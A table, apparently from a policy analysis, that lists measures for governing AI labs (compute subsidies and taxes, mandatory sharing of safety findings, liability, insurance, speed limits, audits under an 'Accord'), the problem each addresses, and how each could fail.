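| Cheaper computing power for one lab | Pressure to cut corners in a race | The subsidy is modest and rivals cut safety to keep up |
| Limits or taxes on computing power | Dangerous speed | Labs would have used enough of the extra power for safety |
| Exemptions for joint research | Duplication and secrecy | Labs agree on smaller safety budgets without sharing results |
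| Compulsory sharing of safety findings | Duplication and secrecy | Labs stop paying for discoveries they must give away |
| Full publication of capability findings | The race | Foreign rivals or criminals use the findings |
| Stricter liability | Harm to outsiders | Labs avoid looking for dangers that could be used against them in court |
| Compulsory insurance through a mutual | Harm to outsiders and unshared research costs | Premiums are too low and labs become less careful |
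| Required safety share | Too little safety research | Labs pay for the wrong research, or the rule adds to existing waste |
| Common limit on speed | The race | Labs learn little while they wait, or one breaks the limit in secret |
| Fewer labs | The race | The remaining labs gain too much power |
| Audits under the Accord | Safeguards that nobody outside has checked | A weak audit gives labs and customers false confidence |
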